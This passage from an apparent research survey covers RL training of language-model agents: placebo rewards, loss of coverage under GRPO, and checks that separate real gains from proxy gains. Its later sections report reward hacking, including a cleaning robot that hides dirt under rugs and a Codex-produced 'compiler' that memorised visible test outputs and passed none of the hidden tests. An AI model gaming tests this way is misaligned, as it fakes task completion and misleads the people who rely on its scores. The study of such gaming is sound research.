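A placebo therefore tests a narrower claim than whether a reward is useful. With the list, training on true observations raised pass@1 by 25.8 points over the untrained model, and training on coin flips raised it by 18.9. If the effects add up, at most 6.9 points, about a quarter of the gain, came from the information in the reward. This is good evidence that a comparison with the untrained model exaggerates the value of prediction, though not that prediction is worthless in other environments or for other models. The audit also doesn't show that coin flips are a good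 training method, because it had no condition that rewarded the agent for completing tasks.

The gain from coin flips recurred on VisualWebArena, where an agent works with screenshots of websites. Coverage rose from 70 to 80 of 201 tasks (p = 0.04). That experiment had no true-observation condition, so it can't show what correct information would have added.

### Placebo text as a training target

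Wang tested whether learning to predict helps an agent that also learns from completed tasks. Adding predictions to the reward had made training collapse in earlier runs. In this test, the agent trained on the ordinary task reward, and the training objective included an extra term called an auxiliary loss. This loss taught the agent to reproduce a given text where its prediction would go. The text was either a true description of the next observation or a placebo. GRPO's division by the standard deviation cannot amplify this loss because it isn't part of the reward.

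The table gives success rates for the 4-billion-parameter model, all with the same random seed. ALFWorld has one set of test games in familiar rooms and another in new rooms.

| Training | Familiar rooms | New rooms |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 42.9% | 42.1% |
| Task reward only, with two passes over each batch | 48.6% | 39.3% |
| Auxiliary loss on random words, without the prediction format | 67.9% | 57.9% |
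| Auxiliary loss on true predictions | 68.6% | 65.0% |
| Auxiliary loss on true predictions shuffled among steps | 81.4% | 73.6% |
| Auxiliary loss on random words in the prediction format | 87.1% | 71.4% |

If the experiment had included only the first and fourth rows, the 26-point gain would have seemed to come from the model's knowledge of its environment. The placebos show that this knowledge wasn't needed. It doesn't follow that random words are better than true predictions, because the two best placebos lead the true predictions by 12.8 and 18.5 points, and Wang makes firm claims only about gaps of at least 25 points with confidence intervals that don't overlap. With a second seed, shuffled text again did better, 67.9% against 57.9%.

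Extra computation on the same data does not explain the gain (second row). Replacing the auxiliary gradient with random noise did not help either. Success in the last checks during training was 43.2%, compared with 49.5% for the task reward alone. The gain seems to come from a consistent push towards unfamiliar text. Wang describes this as regularisation, a constraint that keeps a model from fitting its training data too closely, but the experiments don't establish why it would help an agent complete tasks such as putting away apples.

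The benefit was also unreliable outside ALFWorld. In the small version of WebShop, two runs with true predictions reached 63.0% and 46.0%, compared with 60.0% without the auxiliary loss. A run with shuffled text reached 67.0%.

The same method became unstable when the model had 8 billion parameters. One run with true predictions reached a success rate of 85.0%, compared with 45.0% for the task reward alone. Another fell to zero within 20 steps and stayed there, and its output shrank from 179 to 36 tokens per step. A third had a success rate of 71.9% at step 40 but fell to zero at about step 85. Training with shuffled text reached 79.3% without collapsing. Training with true predictions at half the weight also didn't collapse, and reached 65.1% in the checks during training.

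Wang infers that the risk comes from true predictions at full weight. The evidence that the predictions have to be true is weak, because only one run at this size used shuffled text. Even if shuffled text caused a collapse as often as true predictions did, in two runs out of three, a single run would still have a one in three chance of avoiding it.

### How a random reward can change a model

Rewards assigned by coin flip don't favour any response on average, but each update still changes the model. In a group of eight responses, for example, five might receive a reward of 1, and training makes those five more likely. A lasting improvement requires some reason why these changes don't cancel out, and researchers have proposed several.

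One is *clipping*, which limits how far an update can move the policy. GRPO divides each token's new probability by its probability when the model wrote the response. Once this ratio exceeds 1 + ε, where ε is often 0.2, a positive advantage no longer pushes it higher. A token with a probability of 0.5 can therefore rise by 0.1 before it reaches the limit, but one at 0.01 can rise by only 0.002. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) discusses a proposal by Shao and colleagues that this asymmetry explains why random rewards improved some Qwen mathematics models. On this account, clipping strengthens what the model already tends to write, which for these models was often correct.

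Chen and colleagues derive a bound on the effect of clipping and conclude that it provides no meaningful learning signal of its own. They argue that it instead reduces the entropy of the model's outputs. Without clipping, a standard approximation for one update is

change in entropy ≈ −Cov(log π(y|x), A(x, y)),

where π(y|x) is the probability of response y to prompt x, and A is its advantage. A coin flip is independent of the response, so the covariance is zero and entropy should stay the same. In their experiments it did not, and they trace the decline to clipping.

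Lower entropy helps only when a model's most likely answer is correct. If training sharpens a model until it always gives its most likely answer, it will always solve a problem it used to get right 60% of the time, and always fail one where it used to give the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Consistent with this, Chen and colleagues find that reducing entropy isn't enough for improvement. They report gains from random rewards in the Llama and QwQ model families too, but also cite experiments by Oertell and colleagues in which random rewards gave no consistent benefit and sometimes did harm.

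Clipping can hardly explain the household agents' gains in the audit. Che and colleagues made one update per batch, so the model being updated was still the one that generated the responses. Every ratio was therefore 1, and the clipping limit had no effect. Sharpening alone doesn't fit well either, because a model that only repeats its most common behaviour should not solve many more tasks in 64 attempts.

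The changes in behaviour suggest that the agents lost some bad habits. Without the list, the share of steps spent repeating a cycle fell from 66% to 5% after training on coin flips. The share of steps in which the agent weighed alternative actions rose from 1.0% to 8.3%, according to a language model that labelled a sample of 300. These labels are rough, as the researchers checked 60 steps labelled as a change of mind and confirmed 40.

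None of this shows what pushed the agents in a useful direction. The training objective included a small bonus for varied output, which acted consistently, unlike the coin flips. The audit reports no coin-flip run without that bonus, so its contribution is unknown.

Random rewards can also hurt agents, as the random bonus did in Wang's experiments, but those agents were learning from completed tasks as well. Random rewards may help a model that can barely issue a valid command but hurt one that has a useful reward to learn from.

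### When correct rewards win

In *Mirage or Method?*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested placebo rewards against the correct outcome reward, a comparison the audit lacked. They trained two language models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on mathematics and logic problems, using rewards that were correct, random, incorrect or based only on the answer's format. The table shows accuracy on mathematics problems (MATH500), rule-based reasoning questions (Operation) and logic puzzles (SynLogic).

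| Reward | Qwen, MATH500 | Llama, MATH500 | Qwen, Operation | Llama, Operation | Qwen, SynLogic | Llama, SynLogic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 40.8% | 32.5% | 27.2% | 60.4% | 1.5% | 0.8% |
| Correct | 71.0% | 38.6% | 82.4% | 76.0% | 42.6% | 21.0% |
| Random | 57.5% | 26.8% | 53.6% | 69.2% | 10.2% | 0.0% |
| Incorrect | 57.0% | 26.4% | 60.8% | 70.0% | 0.0% | 0.8% |
| Format only | 55.3% | 31.5% | 37.2% | 68.8% | 1.5% | 0.8% |

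Correct rewards beat format-only, random and incorrect rewards on all eleven test sets, with both models. For Qwen on MATH500, format-only rewards recovered almost half the gain from correct rewards, about as much as random or incorrect rewards did. This is consistent with part of the gain coming from presenting answers properly rather than solving more problems.

Models tolerated bad rewards better when they already had some ability at the task, which Wu and colleagues measured with pass@k before training. Random rewards usually helped where pass@k was high, as for Qwen in mathematics and both models on Operation. Where it was low, random rewards mostly had no effect or did harm, while correct rewards could still produce large gains. In one exception, random rewards raised Qwen's score on SynLogic by almost nine points despite its low starting ability.

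A rival explanation is that Qwen had memorised the test questions. Given the first 60% of each MATH500 problem's text, it completed 21% of the problems word for word. But neither model could complete any Operation question this way, and random rewards still helped both models on those questions. Memorisation may add to the effect in mathematics, but the effect can occur without it.

These results are consistent with the audit because the two correct signals measure different things. Wu and colleagues' correct reward scores the final answer, which is close to the true objective. The true-observation reward scores predictions, and an agent can predict well without choosing good actions.

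The household results without a list of allowed actions also fit the idea that tolerance depends on prior ability, though less obviously. The untrained model solved about 1% of these tasks in 64 attempts, and training on coin-flip feedback raised this to 74%. But the untrained model solved 56% when it had the list, so much of the ability was there before training. Its pass@k was low without the list because it could rarely write a valid command.

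## Why can average success rise while fewer tasks are solvable?

Even a reward that is always correct can be a proxy. Suppose designers want an agent that can handle as many different web forms as possible, and they reward it using a program that checks every booking without error. This training raises average success, but the number of forms the agent can complete at all can fall at the same time.

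### What each measure counts

If an agent solves a task with probability p per attempt, it has a probability of 1 − (1−p)ᵏ of solving it at least once in k independent attempts. A small increase in p adds the same amount to average success on every task. To get its effect on pass@k, multiply that amount by the derivative

d/dp [1 − (1−p)ᵏ] = k(1−p)ᵏ⁻¹.

| Success rate p | pass@8 | Weight of a small gain in average success | Weight of a small gain in pass@8 |
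|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7.7% | 1 | 7.5 |
| 5% | 33.7% | 1 | 5.6 |
| 25% | 90.0% | 1 | 1.1 |
| 50% | 99.6% | 1 | 0.06 |
| 90% | almost 100% | 1 | 0.0000008 |

Suppose training raises success on one form from 90% to 100% and lowers it on another from 5% to 0%. Average success over the two forms rises from 47.5% to 50%, but pass@8 falls from 66.8% to 50%.

### How training loses rare solutions

An agent learns only from the attempts it makes, so training reinforces common solutions more often than rare ones. Suppose that in 30% of attempts the booking agent enters a date correctly by typing it, and in 3% by clicking on a calendar. Both earn a reward of 1, but in 100 attempts training strengthens typing about 30 times and clicking about three. Typing soon accounts for nearly all the successes, which does no harm on this form. But the same network weights control what the agent does on other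 forms. If a few of those accept dates only from a calendar, the agent may stop solving them.

Zhou (2026) explains in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* that rarely solved tasks provide little feedback to correct the drift. At a success rate of 1%, all eight attempts in a group fail 92% of the time, leaving GRPO with no gradient from the outcome reward. Meanwhile, updates from easier tasks keep changing the shared weights, so a rare solution can disappear before training samples it often enough to reinforce it.

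Researchers call the loss of variety *diversity collapse*. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared a 4-billion-parameter model before and after GRPO training on 120 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. The average number of different openings among 16 responses to a problem fell from 15.6 to 3.2, and after training nearly all the responses began the same way.

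Their main experiment suggests that much of the accuracy gain doesn't require this loss. They let the untrained model write each response but used the trained model's next token wherever the two models' first choices differed, which was about 4% of the time. This raised average success from 10.0% to 18.4%, close to the trained model's 19.3%. The combination solved 67.5% of the problems within 256 attempts, compared with 61.4% for the trained model. Mixing whole responses from the two models to reach the same average success solved only 61.45%. The method runs both models at every step, so it is more useful for diagnosis than for saving computing time.

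### Where the curves cross

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after RLVR as they increased the number of attempts. For mathematics, they used Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and a Llama model with 8 billion, all trained using GRPO with correct answers as the only basis for reward. They also tested two models from other training projects. Both versions of each model had the same sampling settings and the same prompts, which contained no worked examples.

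The trained models did better on all six mathematics benchmarks when each model had one attempt per problem, but the untrained models overtook them when allowed tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science problems, the untrained 32-billion-parameter model was about nine points ahead at 128 attempts. Even a lead of nearly 30 points at one attempt disappeared as the number of attempts increased. Yue and colleagues found the same reversal in programming and visual reasoning, and concluded that current RLVR makes a model more reliable at finding solutions it could already find, without adding new ways to reason.

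Coverage totals can hide which tasks changed, so *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) counted the questions that each model solved at least once, before and after training. Most comparisons allowed 1,024 to 16,384 attempts per question. The last row of the table covers only mathematics, with 256 attempts.

| Trained model | Solved before and after | Gained | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
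| ProRL-1.5B-v2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 |
| Nemotron-1-14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 |
| Phi4-Reason-Plus-14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 |
| OLMo-2-0425-1B | 761 | 83 | 104 |

If training had no effect, gains and losses would be about equally common. Chance can't plausibly explain the first two rows, but it would produce splits as uneven as those in the last two more than one time in ten. All the models could still solve most of the tasks they could solve before training, and the two 14-billion-parameter models lost less than 1% of them.

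The reversal is clearest on the task of counting the total number of legs in a list of animals. The trained ProRL model answered 28% of the questions correctly in one attempt, compared with 4% for the untrained model. With 1,024 attempts per question, the trained model answered only 30% correctly at least once, compared with 40% for the untrained model. The extra attempts barely helped the trained model because it was right about 93% of the time on the questions it could solve and almost never right on the others.

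Training doesn't always reduce the number of solvable tasks. On a hard graph-colouring task, ProRL raised success at one attempt from 12% to 96%, and the models before and after training both reached 100% within 2,048 attempts. On three other tasks, the trained model was still ahead at the largest number of attempts. The type of training also matters. With the same starting model and problems, reinforcement learning reduced total coverage on four of six mathematics benchmarks, while supervised training reduced it on none. On Minerva, reinforcement learning led 40.8% to 36.0% at one attempt but trailed 55.2% to 66.9% at 256.

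### Training on tasks that are already solved

According to Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, coverage falls because most updates go to tasks where it has no room to rise. If one of eight attempts succeeds and the true success rate is therefore about 1/8, the chance of solving the task within 256 attempts is already practically 100%. Further training on it can improve average success but not pass@256, and it still narrows what the model writes. (One success in eight can also be luck. At a true rate of 0.2%, it happens in about 1.6% of groups, and pass@256 is only 40%.)

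As a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model trained for 20 passes over about 7,500 problems, the share of problems it solved in at least seven of eight attempts rose from 16% to 64%. Between passes 5 and 20, success on the training problems rose from 68.7% to 77.1%, while success on separate validation problems stayed at about 72%. On two harder benchmarks, average success rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

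Of 976 held-out problems, the model solved 38 only after training and 152 only before it. Many of these changes are uncertain, because a problem solved once in 256 attempts can easily go unsolved in the next 256. But 32 of the problems solved only before training had at least five correct solutions then. If a problem's success rate hadn't changed, the chance that five correct solutions would all fall in the first of two equal sets of attempts is about 3%.

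To test their explanation, Yuan and colleagues trained models only on problems with a particular number of successes in eight attempts. Training only on problems where all eight attempts failed raised pass@256 above the untrained model's on both hard benchmarks. Training on problems with more successes tended to lower it. All-fail groups could contribute because a failure earned −1 and the update did not subtract the group's average. Training then makes the sampled failures less likely, which leaves more probability for other responses, including solutions the model has not yet produced. The model could sometimes solve some of these problems, since a problem with a 5% success rate produces eight failures 66% of the time.

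### Using pass@k as the objective

If coverage is the aim, an obvious remedy is to train on pass@k. By the chain rule, its gradient for a task is

∇pass@k = k(1−p)ᵏ⁻¹ ∇p,

so training directly on pass@k is ordinary training with a different weight on each task. The weight is largest for unsolved tasks, but ∇p also shrinks as successes become rare. In the simplest model, where one adjustable number sets the odds of a correct answer, ∇p is p(1−p) and the product peaks at p = 1/(k+1), or 11% for k = 8. At p = 0 it is zero. The objective can therefore protect and strengthen rare solutions, but it doesn't lead the agent to a first one. Yuan and colleagues cite a related argument by Yu that pass@k is better as a diagnostic of exploration than as an objective.

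Bayesian Boundary Gating (BBG), the paper's own method, comes close to training on pass@k. Because a task's success probability p is unknown, BBG averages the weight k(1−p)ᵏ⁻¹ over the posterior distribution of p given the observed successes, starting from a uniform prior. For n failures in n attempts, the average is k(n+1)/(n+k). With k = 16 and groups of eight attempts, the weight is 6.0 after no successes, 2.1 after one, 0.7 after two and 0.2 after three. BBG skips tasks with four or more successes. It also keeps the penalty of −1 for failures, so it can learn from groups where every attempt fails, while a pure pass@k objective would have nothing to reinforce.

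The table compares BBG with the method it builds on, W-RF, which gives successes less weight than failures. Each cell shows pass@1, then pass@256.

| Benchmark | Untrained | W-RF, 20 passes | W-RF, stopped after 5 | BBG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 64.5%, 96.2% | 76.5%, 94.4% | 74.0%, 96.6% | 75.6%, 96.6% |
| OlympiadBench | 28.5%, 78.5% | 38.5%, 73.7% | 36.3%, 77.4% | 37.1%, 78.5% |
| MinervaMath | 24.4%, 80.9% | 38.9%, 77.9% | 36.0%, 79.4% | 37.1%, 81.1% |
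| AIME 2025 | 7.4%, 53.3% | 9.7%, 53.3% | 9.1%, 53.3% | 9.9%, 63.3% |

BBG kept most of the gain in average success and avoided the loss of coverage. On the first three benchmarks, its pass@1 was 0.9 to 1.8 points lower than the full W-RF run's. Its pass@256 was at most 0.4 points above the untrained model's on these benchmarks, so there is little sign that it added coverage. The ten-point gain on AIME is three of 30 problems in a single run. Stopping W-RF early recovered much of the lost coverage without a new objective.

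Zhou's remedy treats the hardest tasks in nearly the opposite way. Before training on a task, Zhou's method samples eight attempts from the untrained model. If any succeeds, the task gets ordinary GRPO updates. If all fail, the method ignores the outcome reward and only penalises the model for moving away from its original behaviour on that task. About 70% of tasks fell into this second group. On Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad problems, the averages over three training runs were:

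| Model | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| GRPO | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| GRPO with Zhou's penalty | 29.0% | 73.0% |

The gain from the penalty is much larger than the differences between runs. The loss under plain GRPO is only 0.8 points, about the same as the standard deviation between runs, so it is weak evidence of decline. On the easier MATH500, GRPO slightly raised pass@256. Zhou argues that GRPO's losses occur on tasks that the untrained model rarely solves but can solve within 256 attempts, where pass@256 dropped by 39 points. But the paper reports an average of 654 lost tasks of this kind and only 201 lost tasks of all kinds in the same 3,000-problem study. These counts can't both be right under the same definition of a lost task, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

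Yuan and colleagues put most of the weight on tasks where every attempt fails, while Zhou stops learning from them, and both report better coverage. Both methods add a gradient where GRPO has none. Yuan's discourages observed failures, and Zhou's penalty preserves the original behaviour. In a single run, Zhou left out the protected tasks altogether and got a pass@256 of 70.5%, which was a slight improvement but smaller than the penalty's. No experiment compares the two methods on the same model and data.

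### Evidence that training can add coverage

The clearest gain in coverage comes from competitive programming. In *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a 36-billion-parameter model in stages and tested it on 456 contest problems. After supervised training, its average success rate was about 20%. Reinforcement learning on judging whether a program is correct raised this to 26%, but coverage within 256 attempts stayed between 57% and 59%. Reinforcement learning on writing programs then raised average success to about 38% and coverage to about 73%.

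That is about 65 more problems, on a test where a program must pass every check and is very unlikely to do so by luck. The researchers suggest that programming gives richer feedback and allows more solutions than mathematics, but they didn't test this. The baseline model had already had supervised training, so the comparison doesn't show how the final model compares with the original one.

Making a model more reliable at steps it can already perform may also make longer tasks solvable. A model that gets each step right 30% of the time completes five steps in a row 0.24% of the time. If training raises each step to 70%, the model completes all five 17% of the time, and its chance of succeeding at least once in eight attempts (pass@8) rises from 2% to 77%. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, tested this on invented algebra systems. They trained Llama, Qwen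 and Gemma models only on single operations and tested them on sequences of two to five. Of the tasks that a model had failed in all 128 attempts before training, 22.6% reached a success rate of at least 12.5%, and the average success rate on these was about 60%.

The overtraining argument needs a qualification, because training on solved tasks can increase coverage if harder tasks reuse the same steps. Yuan and colleagues calculate the value of an update from its effect on one task. By that measure, raising the success rate on an easy step from 30% to 70% does nothing for pass@256, but the same update can make a different task solvable. The algebra experiment was designed so that harder tasks reused the same steps, yet the Llama and Gemma models still got worse at some single operations they had previously mastered.

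Training can also increase coverage more when the untrained model can barely act, as in the household experiments with coin-flip rewards. There is less room for improvement in mathematics, because untrained models already solve most problems within a few hundred attempts.

### Ability or lucky guesses

A correct final answer doesn't prove that the reasoning was correct, and this matters more as the number of attempts grows. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A program that guessed at random would get 0.1% of problems right per attempt on average, but would "solve" 23% within 256 attempts and 64% within 1,024. Models don't guess evenly, but a model whose faulty reasoning leads to more varied answers will reach more correct ones by chance. Some of the untrained models' lead at large k could therefore come from this variety. The same applies to counting legs.

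Yue and colleagues checked for lucky guesses by reading solutions to problems with a success rate above zero but below 5%. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the untrained model had at least one correct line of reasoning for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, the counts were 5 of 6, after leaving out one unclear case, and 4 of 6. Few problems were solved by lucky guesses alone, and the share was similar for both models, though the sample is small. They also found the reversal in programming, where guessing rarely works.

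A stricter definition of ability avoids most of the problem. Wang, Li and colleagues count a task as solvable only if at least one attempt in eight succeeds on average. The change in coverage looks much smaller by this standard. In the overtraining experiment, at least 120 of the 152 lost problems had fewer than five successes in 256 attempts before training, and 35 of the 38 gained problems had fewer than five afterwards, so none of these would count as solvable. However, the stricter rule discards rare but real solutions along with lucky ones, and a designer with a reliable checker could still use the real ones.

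### Gains and losses in evolving agents

Agents can also gain the ability to solve some tasks and lose it on others when nobody retrains the model. In agent evolution, a program repeatedly edits the prompts, tools and code around a language model and keeps the versions that score well. *Beneath the Surface* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applied four such methods to two agent designs on 97 banking tasks and 89 tasks in a computer terminal. It then tested each of the 16 evolved agents, and the original agent each came from, eight times on every task.

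All 16 agents solved some tasks that the original had never solved and failed some that the original had solved. Average success rose in 11 cases and coverage in 10, and in four cases they moved in opposite directions. One agent on the terminal tasks gained 2.7 points in average success, but its coverage fell from 89.9% to 86.5%, a net loss of three tasks. Another agent, on the banking tasks, gained 5.2 points in average success. It lost ten tasks that the original had solved and gained 13 others, a net gain of three.

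Some of this turnover would happen without any edits. If an agent solves a task 10% of the time, there is a 49% chance that it will solve the task at least once in one of two sets of eight attempts and never in the other. To find out whether the edits had changed behaviour, Wang and colleagues read the records of 22 cases where the number of successes had changed a lot. In eight, the main difference was how the agent managed files and ordered its actions, and success rose in seven of them. In five others, the main difference was whether the agent matched details such as dates or product conditions exactly, and success fell in four.

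## What evidence separates real improvement from a proxy gain?

An agent that does its job and one that only appears to can earn the same proxy reward. Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, built a small example of this, a cleaning robot on a grid of 25 cells with four pieces of dirt and a disposal bin. The robot can carry dirt to the bin one piece at a time, or cover it with a rug. The proxy reward is the number of cells that look clean to a cheap sensor, and the true reward is the number of pieces that reach the bin. Osei ran two hand-written policies on 20 random layouts:

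| Policy | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Hides dirt under rugs | 24.0 | 0 |
| Carries dirt to the bin | 23.9 | 3.6 |

The proxy score alone cannot show whether a policy has also improved on the true reward. A neural network that Osei trained on the proxy ended with a proxy reward of 23 and a true reward of 0.

In this environment, the number of cells that look clean rises by one for each piece of dirt that the robot delivers, hides, or picks up and never delivers. This increase therefore exceeds deliveries by exactly the number of hidden and undelivered pieces. The honest policy started with 20 clean cells and added 3.9, of which 3.6 were deliveries and 0.3 were pieces the robot was still holding at the end. A designer has to count hidden and undelivered pieces to calculate this gap, but the sensor records neither.

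Automatic detectors don't remove the need for a separate measurement. *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) combines six detectors, two of which compare the proxy with a true score. On 2,156 expert-labelled episodes, 78.4% of the alarms were correct and the system found 81.7% of the cases of reward hacking. The detectors themselves labelled the other 13,091 episodes, which the paper acknowledges is circular.

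A designer therefore needs a measure of the true objective, and a comparison that excludes other explanations for a gain. Each of these checks rules out a different false conclusion:

| Check | False conclusion it rules out |
|---|---|
| Score the true objective on held-out tasks | The agent got better at the job, when it only learned to earn the proxy or memorised its training tasks |
| Plot proxy and true score at every checkpoint | Training is still helping, when the true score peaked long ago |
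| Add a run with the outcome reward alone and a placebo run | The dense reward caused the gain, when ordinary training or a side effect did |
| Match compute | The dense reward is the better method, when it only had more resources |
| Repeat the training with several random seeds | The method works, when one run was lucky |
| Fix the endpoint in advance | The agent improved, when someone picked its best moment |
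| Report task coverage beside average success | The agent can solve more tasks, when it only solves familiar ones more often |

### Visible tests and hidden tests

Software agents usually work towards tests that they can run themselves. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, measured how far those tests can mislead. They gave coding agents 30 programming tasks, from a parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. Each visible test checks one feature, and a second set of hidden tests checks the same features in combination. For a database, the visible tests cover joining tables, grouping rows and filtering groups separately, while a hidden test may need all three in one query. The measure is the gap

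Δ = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed.

Most agents scored near the maximum on the visible tests, but their hidden scores varied widely. Claude Code had almost identical visible scores under three different search methods, with gaps of 43 to 48 points between its visible and hidden scores.

The most extreme case was a C compiler. A search program asked another agent, Codex, for successive versions and favoured those with the highest scores on the visible tests. An early version, a real compiler of 7,900 lines, passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. A later version contained a 2,900-line table of the visible test programs and their correct outputs. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones, and the search selected it. Plotting both scores would have shown a designer that the 44-point gain on the visible tests came with a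 43-point loss on the hidden ones, while the real compiler was still available.

A gap between visible and hidden test scores can appear even when an agent doesn't cheat, because the hidden tests are also harder. An agent can honestly build features that work separately but fail together. Zhao and colleagues found this kind of failure far more often than deliberate exploits. When they added tests of combined features to the visible set, the gap on the database task fell from 35 points to 9, but the gap on the compiler grew by 25 points. The gap therefore shows how much the visible score overstates a program's quality, whatever the reason. A program with a small gap may still be incorrect, because the hidden tests are also finite.

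Hidden tests lose their value if designers use them to choose between versions, because the hidden score then becomes another target. Hidden tests also cover only the tasks the agent worked on, so designers need held-out tasks too, to find out whether a trained agent has improved at tasks it has never seen.

### Comparison runs

Singh and colleagues applied most of the checks in the table to dense rewards for mathematics and to a second method, prompt selection. They trained six language models with up to 4 billion parameters, in 1,668 runs, and scored the trained models on held-out problems.

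The first comparison is with outcome-only GRPO, which rewards only a correct final answer. In one set of runs, it raised accuracy by 5.6 points, so a dense reward that produced the same gain would have added nothing. A placebo run tests whether the information in the reward matters. Che and colleagues used one to show that coin-flip rewards gave household agents most of the gain they got from the real reward.

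Other changes to training need placebos too. In prompt selection, a predictor estimates how likely the model is to solve each of 24 problems, and the model trains on eight, mostly those with a predicted chance near one half. This also moves training through the problem set three times as fast. To separate the effect of speed from the effect of choosing problems, Singh and colleagues trained other models on eight problems picked at random from the same 24. Random choice scored 1.0 points lower than prompt selection on one Qwen model and 1.7 points lower on another, so the gain came from the choice of problems.

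The baseline also needs to be well tuned. For the smallest model, doubling the learning rate of outcome-only GRPO raised accuracy by 1.9 points, bringing it level with prompt selection. Without that run, prompt selection would have appeared to give a gain that tuning the baseline could not.

Osei's test of a remedy for the cleaning robot lacks a control of this kind. The remedy adds a penalty for hiding dirt or ending an episode with undelivered dirt, and the true reward rose from 0 to 2 out of a possible 4. But this agent also trained for 800 episodes instead of 500, and demonstrations of honest cleaning made up half of each training batch. In an earlier version, a bug overwrote the demonstrations, and performance fell back towards that of the agent without the penalty. A run with demonstrations and no penalty would show how much the penalty contributed.

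### Matching compute

The dense reward that Singh and colleagues studied most closely takes a lot of computation. They cut each solution at five points and have the model write four continuations from each cut. The share of continuations that reach the correct answer estimates the chance of success from that point. The reward for each segment of the solution is the change in this estimate from the segment's start to its end. The continuations make up 91% of the tokens (words or parts of words) the model generates during training.

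For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the result depends on what the comparison holds equal:

| Held equal | Accuracy with the dense reward, compared with outcome-only GRPO |
|---|---|
| Number of updates | +1.5 points |
| Generated tokens | −14.3 points |
| Training time | −7.8 points |

With a budget of 12.25 million tokens, outcome-only GRPO made 584 updates and training with the dense reward made 50. A comparison at equal updates stops outcome-only GRPO after less than a tenth of its run. The dense reward's disadvantage is smaller at equal training time because the hardware can generate continuations in large batches and does not train on them. Using the whole token budget took 0.14 hours with the dense reward and 0.43 hours without it.

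The token comparison was preregistered, while the other two were exploratory. But the dense reward did worse at equal time in all twelve seeds, and it also did 8 to 10 points worse at equal tokens on three other models.

The dense reward still trailed outcome-only GRPO when it had longer to train. In a further study with longer solutions, Singh and colleagues let it train for as long as outcome-only GRPO took to use its whole budget, and it finished 3.3 points behind. A version that used less compute, with one continuation per cut, finished 1.1 points behind, with a confidence interval for the difference from −2.8 to +0.5, so it may be no worse than outcome-only GRPO. None of the four versions they tried did better than outcome-only GRPO.

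These figures are for small models on mathematics problems with numeric answers, and the result at equal time also depends on the hardware. More generally, a dense reward can improve each update and still be a poor use of a fixed budget.

### Why a good gradient was not enough

Long training runs are expensive, so researchers sometimes check first whether the update from a reward points in the right direction. Outcome-only GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same credit, so it can only make whole attempts more or less likely. A dense reward can also favour one part of an attempt over another. Singh and colleagues isolated the component of the update that does this and compared it with the same component of an independent estimate of the gradient, the direction in which accuracy rises fastest.

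The reward passed the test, with an average cosine of 0.84. Shuffling the reward among the segments of each solution lowered the cosine to −0.01, so the test detected useful information. Yet at a high weight, the same reward halved accuracy while the alignment stayed nearly perfect.

A cosine measures the direction of an update but not its size, and a direction that raises accuracy over a short step can lower it over a long one. The runs with the high weight ended about 30 times as far from the initial model as those with low weights in KL divergence, which measures how much a model's output probabilities have changed. Their outputs also became much more random. Singh and colleagues consider this consistent with over-optimising the reward.

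A cosine also ignores noise and cost. Their second test takes these into account. Let u be an update, h the gradient of accuracy, and L a limit on how quickly that gradient changes. A step of size η along u then has an expected gain of at least

η E⟨u, h⟩ − (L/2) η² E‖u‖².

Choosing the best η gives a gain proportional to

(E⟨u, h⟩)² / E‖u‖²,

which they call the efficiency of the update. It is high when updates point along the gradient on average and vary little around it. The dense reward was 1.56 times as efficient as outcome-only GRPO per update. But each update used about eleven times as many tokens, so per token it was only 0.145 times as efficient. The test thus predicted the loss at equal tokens, and it correctly ranked the versions with one, two and four continuations.

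Efficiency per token predicted the size of a difference less well. To make a forecast, Singh and colleagues assumed that a reward twice as efficient per token would reach any given accuracy with half the tokens. They tested this on a reward that needs no continuations, because a small learned model predicts the chance of success from each partial solution. Its efficiency per token was 1.36, which implied an average lead of 2.0 points during training, but the actual lead was 0.2. For all five rewards they checked, the forecast was too high by 0.8 to 1.8 points, which is as large as the gains they sought. The formula describes one ideal step from the initial model, while training takes many steps of a fixed size with a different optimiser, and the model changes along the way.

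### Seeds and endpoints

Two runs of the same method can score differently because the random seed determines which problems come first and which attempts the model makes. To reduce this noise, Singh and colleagues compared methods on the same problems and evaluation samples under each seed, and analysed the difference within each pair. Even so, a gain from prompt selection that appeared in six seeds on one model did not recur in eighteen new seeds.

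A confidence interval can entirely leave out variation between training runs. *GlyphBench* (2026) reports that a model trained in its environments scored 1.19 points higher than one trained on mathematics, with an interval from 0.38 to 2.02. The interval comes from resampling the test problems, so it describes only these two trained models. The paper notes that measuring variation between runs requires repeated experiments.

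Choosing the endpoint after seeing the results makes noise look like improvement. Suppose an agent's success rate stays at 50% throughout training, and a designer measures it at 20 checkpoints, using 200 new attempts each time. Each measurement has a standard deviation of 3.5 points, so the best of the 20 will be about 6.6 points too high on average. The same bias occurs when a designer tries 20 versions of a reward and reports only the best result.

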